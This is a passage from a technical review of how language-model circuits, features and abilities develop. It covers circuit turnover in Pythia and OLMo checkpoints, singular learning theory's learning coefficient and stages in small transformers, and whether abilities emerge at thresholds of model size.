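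The paths between neurons and heads show how this was possible. Yao and colleagues took the 32 top-ranked neurons at each checkpoint and measured how much of their effect passed through L15 H7 or L13 H7. Early on, the neurons acted through L15 H7. Midway, many of those in layers before 13 acted through both heads, and by the end most neurons were linked mainly to L13 H7. Any later head can use what a neuron adds to the residual stream, so L13 H7 could start responding to neurons that already supplied L15 H7 without those neurons having to change first.

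The new route also differed from the old one. The two heads in layer 15 took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject itself. L13 H7 did too at first, but it came to rely on the position of the preposition as well, for example "near" in "The guard near the doctors". At the end of training, that link had about half as much effect as the direct link to the subject. Layer 15 is the last layer of pythia-1b, but later neurons can process the output of a head in layer 13. The small circuit the team assembled for the final model includes eight such neurons.

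The ten runs of pythia-410m followed the same broad pattern but varied a good deal. Two had an unusual disturbance late in training. In the other eight, the median number of neurons fell from about 470 at step 2,000 to 14 at the end. The number did not keep falling until the end in every run, and in two of the eight it rose to about twice its lowest value or more.

No model, including pythia-1b, had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end. However, the third head may hardly matter, since in pythia-1b it scored only 7% at step 2,000 and 6% at the end. The top head is more informative, and it changed in four of the eight undisturbed runs. In one of those four, a head in layer 22 led with 85% at step 2,000, but a head in layer 16 led with 49% at the end. In one of the other four, the same head led at both points, and its score rose from 80% to 88%. When the top head changed, the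 new one could be in an earlier or a later layer, and the team has no explanation for the change.

### What a loss spike does

The other two runs of pythia-410m, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss when training becomes unstable. Van der Wal and colleagues, who released most of the ten runs, had already singled these two out because they later did badly on general tests.

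The number of neurons needed for agreement rose sharply at the same points in training as these setbacks, around step 83,000 for seed 3 and step 123,000 for seed 4. With seed 3, none of the 12 neurons in the circuit at step 50,000 were among the 30 at the end, and with seed 4, only one of 35 remained. Over the same period, the undisturbed runs kept nearly all the members of the smaller set.

Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree and had to relearn it. Its circuit ended with 255 neurons, apparently because training finished before the circuit could shrink again. In seed 3, agreement did not suffer at the checkpoints that Yao and colleagues examined, even though the circuit had an entirely new list of neurons. This is the study's clearest case of a large change that a behavioural test would miss. It is also the best candidate for abrupt rewiring, since the number of neurons in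 the circuit rose again just when the loss spiked. But the two lists of neurons are 93,000 steps apart, so they don't show how many of the old neurons dropped out during the spike.

### A change of training data

Developers also change a model's training on purpose. OLMo-2-1B's developers, for example, switched to curated data for the final stage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani measured circuits before and after two versions of that stage, each of which added about 51 billion tokens to the 4 trillion of the first stage.

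Necessity here is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit rather than a random set of the same size and make-up, divided by the model's original accuracy. For the indirect-object task, necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the first stage, but only 9–13% after the final stage. The final stage lengthened training by just 1.3%, so the drop would count as abrupt relative to the training time before it.

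It is much less certain whether the circuit rewired. Necessity can fall because the random ablation has become more harmful. Suppose a model scores 80% when intact, 20% without its circuit and 60% without a random set. Its necessity is 50%. If the score without the random set later falls to 28%, necessity falls to 10%, although the circuit matters as much as before. OLMo-2-1B is sensitive to this because it has only 272 heads and MLP blocks in total, and removing even a few at random lowers accuracy substantially.

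The circuit's definition may also have contributed. Li and Subramani included only components that ranked highly in at least 95% of the examples. For the top 10% of components, these shared components made up 19–26% of a typical example's circuit during most of the first stage, but only 7% after the final stage. The model may have started to handle different sentences with different components, which would be a real reorganisation, or more components may have fallen just below the cut-off. On the colour-copying test, which the model learned during the final stage, the shared portion rose from at most 15% for most of the earlier training to 30–33%.

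The result also depends on how researchers score the components. An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, used plain attribution patching instead of EAP-IG. In that version, ablating the indirect-object circuit often did less harm than ablating random components, even before the final stage. Accuracy on this task had also varied more during training than accuracy on most of the others, so the behaviour may not have been settled to begin with. Training switched to the curated data and the lower learning rate at the same time, so even if the circuit did change, the cause would be unclear.

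New data can also add abilities and damage old ones. When Yao, Li and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large facts about invented concepts, the density of the concepts' circuits rose sharply at first, then settled. Next, they trained the model on different texts, which made it partly forget the concepts. Density and the average core number rose briefly, declined gradually and settled again. The researchers suggest that the new knowledge became temporarily entangled with the old circuits. The model also tended to forget a concept more if its circuit was denser. The rank correlation was 0.46, about the same as between density and learning.

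These curves show fast change in response to new data, but they are weak evidence about rewiring under settled behaviour, because the model was learning the concepts in one stage and forgetting them in the other. Density would also stay the same if a circuit replaced all its edges.

### A change of objective

A more drastic intervention is to change what the model has to predict. Most models in this literature are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead starts with some or all of the tokens hidden and fills them in over several rounds, and it can use the text on both sides of a gap. Training one from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some developers convert an autoregressive model by training it further to fill in hidden tokens.

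*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with the diffusion models converted from them, Dream and DiffuLLaMA respectively. Two of the tasks, the indirect-object task and the task about years, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two also depend on later text. Countdown asks for a sum that combines given numbers to reach a target, and infilling asks for a missing phrase between two passages. The team checked this division by measuring how much a diffusion model's uncertainty about a token fell when the model could see the text after that token.

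For each task, Kong and colleagues chose 500 examples that both models in a pair solved. They kept the 1,000 edges with the largest EAP-IG scores in each model. They also calculated the average layer of the highest-scoring computation,

Σ l·Aₗ / Σ Aₗ,

where Aₗ is the total score in layer l. The table converts their Jaccard similarities into the approximate number of edges that the two lists share.

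| Task | Shared edges, Qwen pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Shared edges, LLaMA pair | Average layer, LLaMA pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Years | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

On Countdown and infilling, the main computation moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs. It moved less on the task about years, and slightly later on the indirect-object task. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves or reorganises the old computation depending on what the task requires. The changes in average layer support this better than the number of shared edges. In the Qwen pair, infilling kept more of its edges than the indirect-object task did, even though its computation moved further.

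All the comparisons use examples that both models got right, so the models' accuracy on those examples was identical. Yet on Countdown the two Qwen models shared only 16 of their top 1,000 edges. This does not prove that the old edges had stopped working, because the lists leave out weaker edges and the team did not treat them as complete circuits. But noise around the 1,000-edge cut-off does not easily explain such a small overlap combined with a shift of more than 11 layers.

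Conversion changed the objective, the training data and the text available to each attention head, so the study can't show which of these changes moved the computation. It also can't show how fast the computation moved, because it compares only the models before and after conversion. A series of checkpoints from one conversion would show whether the old and new routes both contributed to the computation for a while, as the two heads did in pythia-1b.

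### Interchangeable parts or a new method?

A model's algorithm may be fixed early in training, with only the parts that carry it out changing afterwards. The indirect-object scores are the best evidence for this. Alternatively, the model may keep reorganising in ways that matter but that ordinary tests do not detect. The late takeover by L13 H7 and the new neurons after the loss spike fit this second explanation better, but neither shows that the algorithm changed.

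Which reading is right depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes. If it includes only detecting, carrying and using the subject's number, the algorithm in pythia-1b could hardly have changed while the model still got the verbs right. The algorithm did change if it also includes the extra route through the preposition and the neurons that process the head's output.

A better test would be to look for sentences on which the old and new circuits behave differently. Yao and colleagues showed that their final circuit also controls agreement in sentences with relative clauses, such as "The guard that liked the doctor", and in sentences from Wikipedia. Ablating it removed 73–86% of the agreement gap. They report such tests only for the final model. If the circuit at step 2,000 worked just as well on all these sentences, the parts were probably interchangeable. If it worked only on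 sentences with a preposition, the model had moved from a narrow method to a general one. The checkpoints needed for this comparison are public.

There is weak evidence that the answers did change. Of the 192 sentence pairs in the test, pythia-1b got two wrong at step 2,000 and ten wrong at the end of training. The later errors involved a second noun whose number differed from the subject's, as in "The guard near the doctors". Nobody has shown that the new route caused these errors, and an increase of eight is small. But an average agreement gap would have hidden the increase, because the gap grew over the same period.

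For ordinary training without loss spikes, the evidence suggests that a circuit's components are gradually replaced while its algorithm stays broadly the same. Tigges and colleagues infer that researchers can learn something about earlier and later versions of a model by analysing the finished one. That seems right for the broad algorithm, at least on simple tasks in Pythia, the only model family they studied, but it would be risky to assume the same of particular heads. L15 H7 accounted for about half of the model's verb agreement at step 2,000 but only 4% at the end.

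## Does a whole network develop in distinct stages?

The evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers chose in advance, such as verb agreement and copying. A network could reorganise in ways that these tasks would not reveal. Singular learning theory can be used to look for such changes without choosing a task, because it describes how the loss depends on all the weights together. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models in which many weight settings compute the same function, as happens in neural networks.

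### How more data changes the favoured solution

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which differs from ordinary training, where the network has one set of weights at a time. A Bayesian learner starts with probability spread over all possible sets of weights and shifts it towards those that fit the data better. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

Take a group of similar settings whose best members have an average loss of L per example. Those members give a set of n examples a probability of e^(−nL). The group's share of the posterior also depends on how many of its settings do almost as well. The fraction whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Differences in loss below about 1/n hardly affect the posterior, so the fraction that counts is about n^(−λ). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the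 group's free energy, leaving out smaller terms:

F = nL + λ log n.

The group with the lowest free energy has the largest share of the posterior.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. If the loss rises as a sum of squares in d directions and stays flat in all the others, λ is d/2. For the two weights that must multiply to 1, the loss is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1 and rises only in the direction away from it, so λ is ½, compared with 1 for a two-weight model with no flat direction.

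Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower than a simple one's, but its coefficient is 5 higher. With 1,000 examples, the better fit gives the complex solution an advantage of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, but the penalty for its extra complexity is 5 × log 1,000, or about 34.5, so the simple solution has nearly all the probability. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is only 46, so the complex solution has nearly all of it. The advantage and penalty are equal at about 4,170 examples, and the complex solution's share of the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 3,920 and 4,420 examples.

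That switch is fairly sharp, but it changes only each solution's share of the probability. Both solutions exist at every n, and each keeps the same weights. A network in training has one set of weights at a time and would have to move from one solution to the other in small steps. The formula does not give the length of that path or guarantee that training will follow it.

### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

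Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate a local learning coefficient around each checkpoint. They start from the saved weights, take many small training steps with added noise, and use a penalty to keep the weights nearby. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during these steps − loss at the checkpoint),

where β sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. If the loss is a sum of squares and the penalty is weak, each direction in which it rises adds ½ to the estimate on average, and each flat direction adds nothing. The total is then half the number of directions that matter, as it should be.

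### Polygons in a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a network simple enough to draw. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the toy model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This version squeezes six numbers into two and then tries to restore the original six, only one of which is ever above zero. Its output is

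ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W is an arrow in a plane that represents one of the six inputs.

In many of the solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the six inputs, and a hexagon represents all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. The coefficients differ by 1.5 because three numbers are fixed in the hexagon but free in the pentagon: two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one entry of b.

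The two main terms of the free energy predict a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for each solution, which moved the prediction to about 600. When they sampled from the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. The theory did well here, but the constants shifted the prediction by a third, even though they become negligible with unlimited data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that such errors could be very large in networks with many weights.

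Chen and colleagues then trained the network by gradient descent. Its loss plateaued at values that matched known polygons and their variants, and the estimated coefficient rose each time the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. One sequence went from squares to pentagons. This looks like saddle-to-saddle dynamics, with complexity increasing at each stage.

But they never saw gradient descent go from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the training set had 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The training set stayed the same size throughout each run, so the changes that did occur cannot have come from adding examples.

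### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the estimate to a language model with two layers of attention heads, no MLP blocks and about 3 million weights. They smoothed the curve of the coefficient, plotted it against the logarithm of training time, and placed a boundary wherever the curve was almost flat, so each stage is a period when the coefficient was changing.

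They then looked for changes in the model that matched each stage. The last column of the table compares the length of each stage with the amount of training before it.

| Stage | Steps | Main change found | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | – |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses word order and learns common phrases | 6.2 times |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form | 0.3 times |
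| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | 1.0 times |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None identified | 1.9 times |

None of these stages was abrupt compared with the training before it, and they overlapped. The heads of the future induction circuit began to connect during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs, and the previous-token heads kept strengthening through LM4. The coefficient still changed in the final stage, LM5, but *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) repeats that the stage's main developments remain undetermined.

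Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples. It first learned the best prediction it could make without the examples, and by step 40,000 it had learned to use them. During the next two stages, which lasted until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in its final rescaling layer shrank to zero, and the coefficient fell.

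The coefficient also fell during LM3. Neither the theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics nor the usual switch from a simple solution to a complex one explains this fall. A lower coefficient at the same loss would reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is an open problem.

Any smooth curve that rises and falls is flat at each peak and trough, so their method of drawing boundaries would divide even a gentle wave into stages. A logarithmic time axis also makes late changes look steeper, so the same steady drift could be classified as a pause early in training and as part of a stage later. In the regression model, more familiar measures of the loss's curvature showed no clear boundaries.

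### Following one head at a time

A coefficient for the whole network can hide changes in its parts, so Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured single heads in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They used the same kind of two-layer model, with eight heads in each layer, over 50,000 training steps. For the weight-refined coefficient, they let only one head's weights move during the noisy steps. For the data-refined version, they measured the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code.

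The curves for different heads started out similar and then diverged. Grouping the curves by shape sorted the heads into types that matched their roles, including induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that had memorised common phrases. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many phrases ended with higher coefficients than heads that followed a simple rule.

The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a higher coefficient on code. Ablation confirmed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and symbols. It also formed several thousand steps after the other, so the stage in which "induction heads form" was not a single event, even in a model with only two of them.

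Wang and colleagues also used the refined coefficients to find a case of rewiring. Until about step 8,500, heads in both layers memorised simple phrases independently. Some first-layer heads then began to lose this information and to provide input to second-layer heads instead. One of those second-layer heads specialised in closing brackets and quotation marks. To test the connection, the team replaced the input this head received from the first-layer phrase heads with what it would receive if they were ablated. The replacement began to hurt the prediction of nested closing marks at about the time expected from the coefficients. By the end of training, it had little effect on simple parentheses, which the second-layer head could handle without input from those first-layer heads.

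This change began during LM4, the stage named after induction heads. The name refers to the stage's most visible change, but another circuit was reorganising at the same time.

The theory defines the coefficient at a local minimum of the loss, but a network in the middle of training is unlikely to be at one, so these estimates may be inaccurate even with more sampling. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the exact values are correct, but they expect the ranking of heads to be right.

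### Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian path?

The main objection to this programme is that a theory of posteriors need not describe training. Gradient descent follows one path through the weights, and that path may never reach a solution that holds a large share of the posterior. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on all three studies, acknowledged in an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, that the move from Bayesian learning to gradient descent is "not a theoretically justified step at this point". *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the connection as a central open question.

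The missing hexagon is one example of the gap. A commenter on the online essay *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives another example, which is that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers when a general solution is available. The commenter argues that this makes no sense unless training and Bayesian sampling are very different processes.

The defence starts from the fact that training and the Bayesian posterior both depend on the shape of the same loss. In the toy model, the same polygons explained both the posterior and the pauses in training. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, though a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two solutions are far apart or a high barrier separates them. Their analysis supported the proposal for most of the transitions they saw and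 was inconclusive for two.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where some regions are easier to reach than others. Under their assumptions, the distribution of weights settles locally into a version of the posterior modified to account for which regions gradient descent can reach. But the result requires the learning coefficient to be roughly constant in the region, which they say tends to hold away from phase transitions. It therefore supports using Bayesian ideas between phase transitions more than during them.

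The evidence for stages in small transformers does not depend on the answer to this question. Hoogland and colleagues measured the coefficient during an actual training run, and most of the stages matched changes they found by other means. The theory's explanation of why those stages occur is much less certain, and Hoogland and colleagues describe the link to Bayesian learning as an analogy.

### A dictionary shared across checkpoints

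Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also studied development without starting from a task, but they tracked the features a model represents. A feature here is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun. They studied the middle layers of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, using 32 of the 154 checkpoints.

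They trained a crosscoder, which is a dictionary of features shared across all 32 checkpoints. For each token x, the crosscoder produces one list of feature strengths, fᵢ(x), most of them zero. It then rebuilds the model's activity at each checkpoint t as

Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ(t) + a constant,

where dᵢ(t) is the direction of feature i at that checkpoint. The strengths are the same for every checkpoint, but the directions can differ. This lets researchers follow one feature even if its direction rotates during training.

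The length of dᵢ(t), called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present. The crosscoder's training penalises long directions for active features at every checkpoint, so a direction that does not help rebuild the model's activity shrinks almost to zero. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each feature directly from that activity. The classifiers' errors fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87.

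Some features were present in the random starting weights. They weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most others began to form at around step 1,000 and peaked at many different times. Some grew gradually and others appeared abruptly. Most then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that first appeared then had to be present at nearly all 21 to last that long.

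This persistence is compatible with the turnover of attention heads in Pythia. A feature shows what information is present at one layer, not which components put it there or use it. A model could keep its "plural subject" feature while a different head took over carrying that information to the verb.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Pythia 1B already had strong induction heads by step 3,000, so the late features probably reflect further development of induction rather than its first appearance. In the smaller model, more complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

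### From word statistics to features

If most features start at step 1,000, something else must explain the steep fall in loss before then. Ge and colleagues found that during that fall, the models were learning how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. Their predictions soon came close to these frequencies, and the loss approached the lowest value possible using these statistics alone. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical learning phase and the period after it the feature learning phase.

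They also measured how much of the available space the features occupied, counting features with overlapping directions as taking up less. This total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the dimensions in the smaller model. They suggest that the model compresses its initial features to make room for new ones. Around step 1,000, most features also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions.

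The network may have learned more in the first phase than Ge and colleagues detected. Wang and colleagues point out that a transformer can predict a token from the one before it using only its input and output weights. The middle layers, where Ge and colleagues looked for features, add little to that prediction. A crosscoder also searches for features that are active on only a few tokens, so it is poorly suited to finding computation spread across all of them.

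Ge and colleagues connected the features to circuits by estimating how much each feature contributed to a task. For "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns and plural subjects appeared first in the smaller model. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the ends of those phrases, came later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Ablating a few dozen features disrupted performance on the task, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it.

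This resembles pythia-1b, where the head that took over verb agreement came to rely on the preposition as well as the subject. In both cases, the model added information about sentence structure after it had begun to track number. Because the two studies used different models and methods, together they are better evidence that the algorithm changed than a list of heads is. Neither study tested whether the early and late versions give different answers on sentences designed to distinguish them.

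### Boundaries or labels?

The order of the stages is more certain than the boundaries between them. Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other seeds, and both their small model and Pythia learned simple token statistics first. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found a matching order in models' outputs. The influence of single-token frequencies rose sharply and then declined, while the influence of five-token sequences grew.

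If a network develops in distinct stages, many of its parts should change together at each boundary and much less before and after it. The best candidate for such a boundary is step 1,000 in Pythia, but the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so features that began forming hundreds of steps apart could all seem to start at once. In the two-layer model, which researchers could observe more closely, the heads developed on different schedules and the stages overlapped, so "stage" is mostly a label for whatever is changing fastest.

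The statistics of the training text also affect how separate the stages look, and whether there are two at all. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages with vocabularies of different sizes. In one kind of language, the length of the first stage grew in proportion to the vocabulary size, and the length of the second grew roughly with its cube, so doubling the vocabulary made the second stage about four times as long relative to the first. In another kind, doubling the vocabulary increased this ratio only about 2.5 times, and in a third there was a single stage.

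Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, and Murfet told Filan that it was unclear whether the theory's phases matter for very large models at all. Predicting a change before it happens would be a stronger test. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the learning coefficient to do this, and that researchers have so far matched its movements to known events only after training.

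## Do abilities appear at a threshold of model size?

The stages described so far occur while one network trains. The best-known claims about sudden change in language models compare finished networks of different sizes. Those claims started a dispute about what counts as a real jump, which led researchers to train hundreds of runs that differ only in their random seed. They found that whether a model has an ability can depend on chance.

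### The claim and the reply

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. They collected dozens of examples from published tests. On short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion. On a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, while Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, beat chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

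They also pointed out that a test requiring an exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can hide steady improvement. When they measured the loss on six of the tasks, it fell as models grew, even among models whose accuracy was still near chance.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score was the main cause of the jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

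| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Small models can also appear to lack an ability because the test has too few questions. If a model gets each token right half the time, it gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, and it will probably score zero on a test with 100 questions.

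Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. When they used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that had supplied many of the claimed examples of abilities appearing at a threshold. More than 92% of those examples used one of two all-or-nothing scores: whether the output matched the answer exactly, or whether the right option had the highest probability.

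### What the choice of score leaves open

A survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reports that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, the chance of a correct digit is 22%, 43% and 93%. The two larger models are almost four doublings in size apart, and the chance rises no faster per doubling between them than between the two smaller models. A few widely spaced model sizes can't show how steep a change is, just as checkpoints that are too far apart can't.

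However, the formula assumes that p improves and doesn't explain what happens inside a model as p rises, or whether p rises smoothly on every kind of problem. Berti and colleagues also object that counting wrong tokens is a poor way to measure arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. On several tasks, including modular arithmetic, the jump remained even with scores that give partial credit.

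Some jumps also persist under a different score when researchers measure progress by loss instead of model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at many points in training on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on a similar exam in Chinese. Both accuracy and the probability the model gave to the right option stayed near chance until the model's overall loss fell below a certain level, then improved. According to Berti and colleagues, models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss. If so, the threshold depends on how well a model predicts text, and size matters mainly because larger models reach that point sooner.

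In another study the survey covers, Sun and Wang compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp jump on any of twelve tests. This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it sounds, because models with different designs and training data could have thresholds at different sizes, and the average over all of them would still be smooth.

### Hundreds of runs at one size

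Most of these studies used one training run per size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from different seeds, with 250 runs per size for counting and 200 for addition. For counting, the model received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. For addition, it wrote the digits of the sum in reverse order, with hints marking their positions. They trained the models on counts of up to 30 numbers and sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 60 numbers and 40 digits.

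At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer problems and one that mostly failed. A curve with one run per size could therefore look sudden or smooth by chance. For counting, performance jumped sharply with size in the runs with seed 93, but improved almost in a straight line in those with seed 205. The starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another, so each curve is a series of separate draws.

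The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a measure that changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the groups. For this measure, they took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over all the answers. The groups were more clearly separated for addition than for counting, where the losses of the failed runs were more spread out.

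As models grew, the most common accuracy on addition across runs jumped from low to high. But the share of runs that passed 20% accuracy rose gradually over most of the range of sizes, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. This supports a third position in the dispute, that the jump is real because each run either has the ability or largely lacks it, but the chance that a run has it changes smoothly with size.

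Scores can seem to jump at a certain model size even when the chance of success rises steadily with size. In an invented example, successful training runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises in equal steps, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, where all the smaller models fail and all the larger ones succeed. Another researcher, using different random seeds, may see the jump at a different size.

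As models get larger, average accuracy across training runs can even fall while the accuracy of successful runs rises. When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting models, mean accuracy first dropped and then recovered. The drop came from a lower chance of success, since mean accuracy among the runs that passed 50% rose throughout.

### A minimum capacity

The odds of success begin to rise only once a model reaches a certain size. In models with eight attention heads per layer, highly successful runs on addition first appeared at three layers. In six-layer models, they first appeared at two heads per layer. At those sizes, the runs split abruptly into two distinct groups rather than gradually spreading apart. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. For counting, one layer was never enough at any width, although one-layer models were nearly perfect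 at the lengths they had trained on.

There is a size threshold here, but it lies below the size at which a typical run succeeds. It may also look sharper than it is, because layers can only be added whole and going from two to three makes a network about 50% larger. A minimum depth does make sense for some tasks, since a problem that takes several steps in sequence may need a matching number of layers, as Wei and colleagues noted.

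Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU across the 80 runs |
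|---|---|
| 5% | Near zero in most runs |
| 10% | Two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. A score near zero therefore means the model did not answer in the required format. The two groups at 10% differ mainly in whether they learned that format, which is a much simpler ability than answering exam questions. The groups remained distinct when the researchers measured loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were a single group (p < 0.001). A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned the format reliably from the same mixture.

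Most of each network kept its original weights in this experiment, so the models were relearning an ability, and a model that had never had it might learn differently. Baherwani and colleagues studied ordinary training, testing a simple repetition task on ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All ten runs learned the task at 160 million and at 410 million weights, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

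That difference in timing could by itself create an apparent threshold of model size, because training may end before every model has learned the task. Suppose smaller models learn a task at times spread evenly between steps 100,000 and 200,000, and larger models between steps 50,000 and 150,000. If training ends at step 143,000, as it does for Pythia, 43% of the smaller models and 93% of the larger ones will have the ability. The smaller models that lack it may have needed only more training.

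Baherwani and colleagues suspect that larger models learn sooner because they have more attention heads, each with a separate chance to learn a useful pattern. On their artificial tasks, adding heads consistently helped. If each head independently had a 5% chance of learning the pattern in time, at least one would do so in 34% of models with 8 heads, 56% of those with 16 and 81% of those with 32. The share of models that learned the pattern would rise smoothly with the number of heads, even though each model would either have learned it or not. But heads in real models are unlikely to learn independently, and many abilities need several heads.

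### Smooth totals from sudden parts

The two groups appear only on particular tasks. Across the 80 Qwen runs, performance on MMLU was split, but the overall training loss formed a single smooth group. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes how the loss could be smooth despite many sudden changes.

Their model rests on three assumptions. What a network learns consists of separate units, called quanta, and the network either has learned each one or has not. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. And the frequency with which text calls for the k-th most useful quantum is proportional to

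k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number. If every missing quantum costs the same amount of loss when the text calls for it, the excess loss after learning the first n quanta is roughly proportional to n^−α.

If α = 1, a network with 10 quanta lacks the one it needs on 5.8% of tokens, a network with 20 on 3.0%, and a network with 40 on 1.5%. Each quantum arrives in one step, but the later ones are needed so rarely that the total loss appears to fall smoothly. If every quantum also takes up the same number of weights, a network twice as large can hold twice as many, and the loss falls smoothly with size.

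To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of the odd-or-even task that Dong also used, each with its own three relevant bits out of 100. Some versions were much more common than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped at a different time, while the average loss over all versions fell smoothly. Network size had a similar effect to training time, since larger networks had learned more of the versions.

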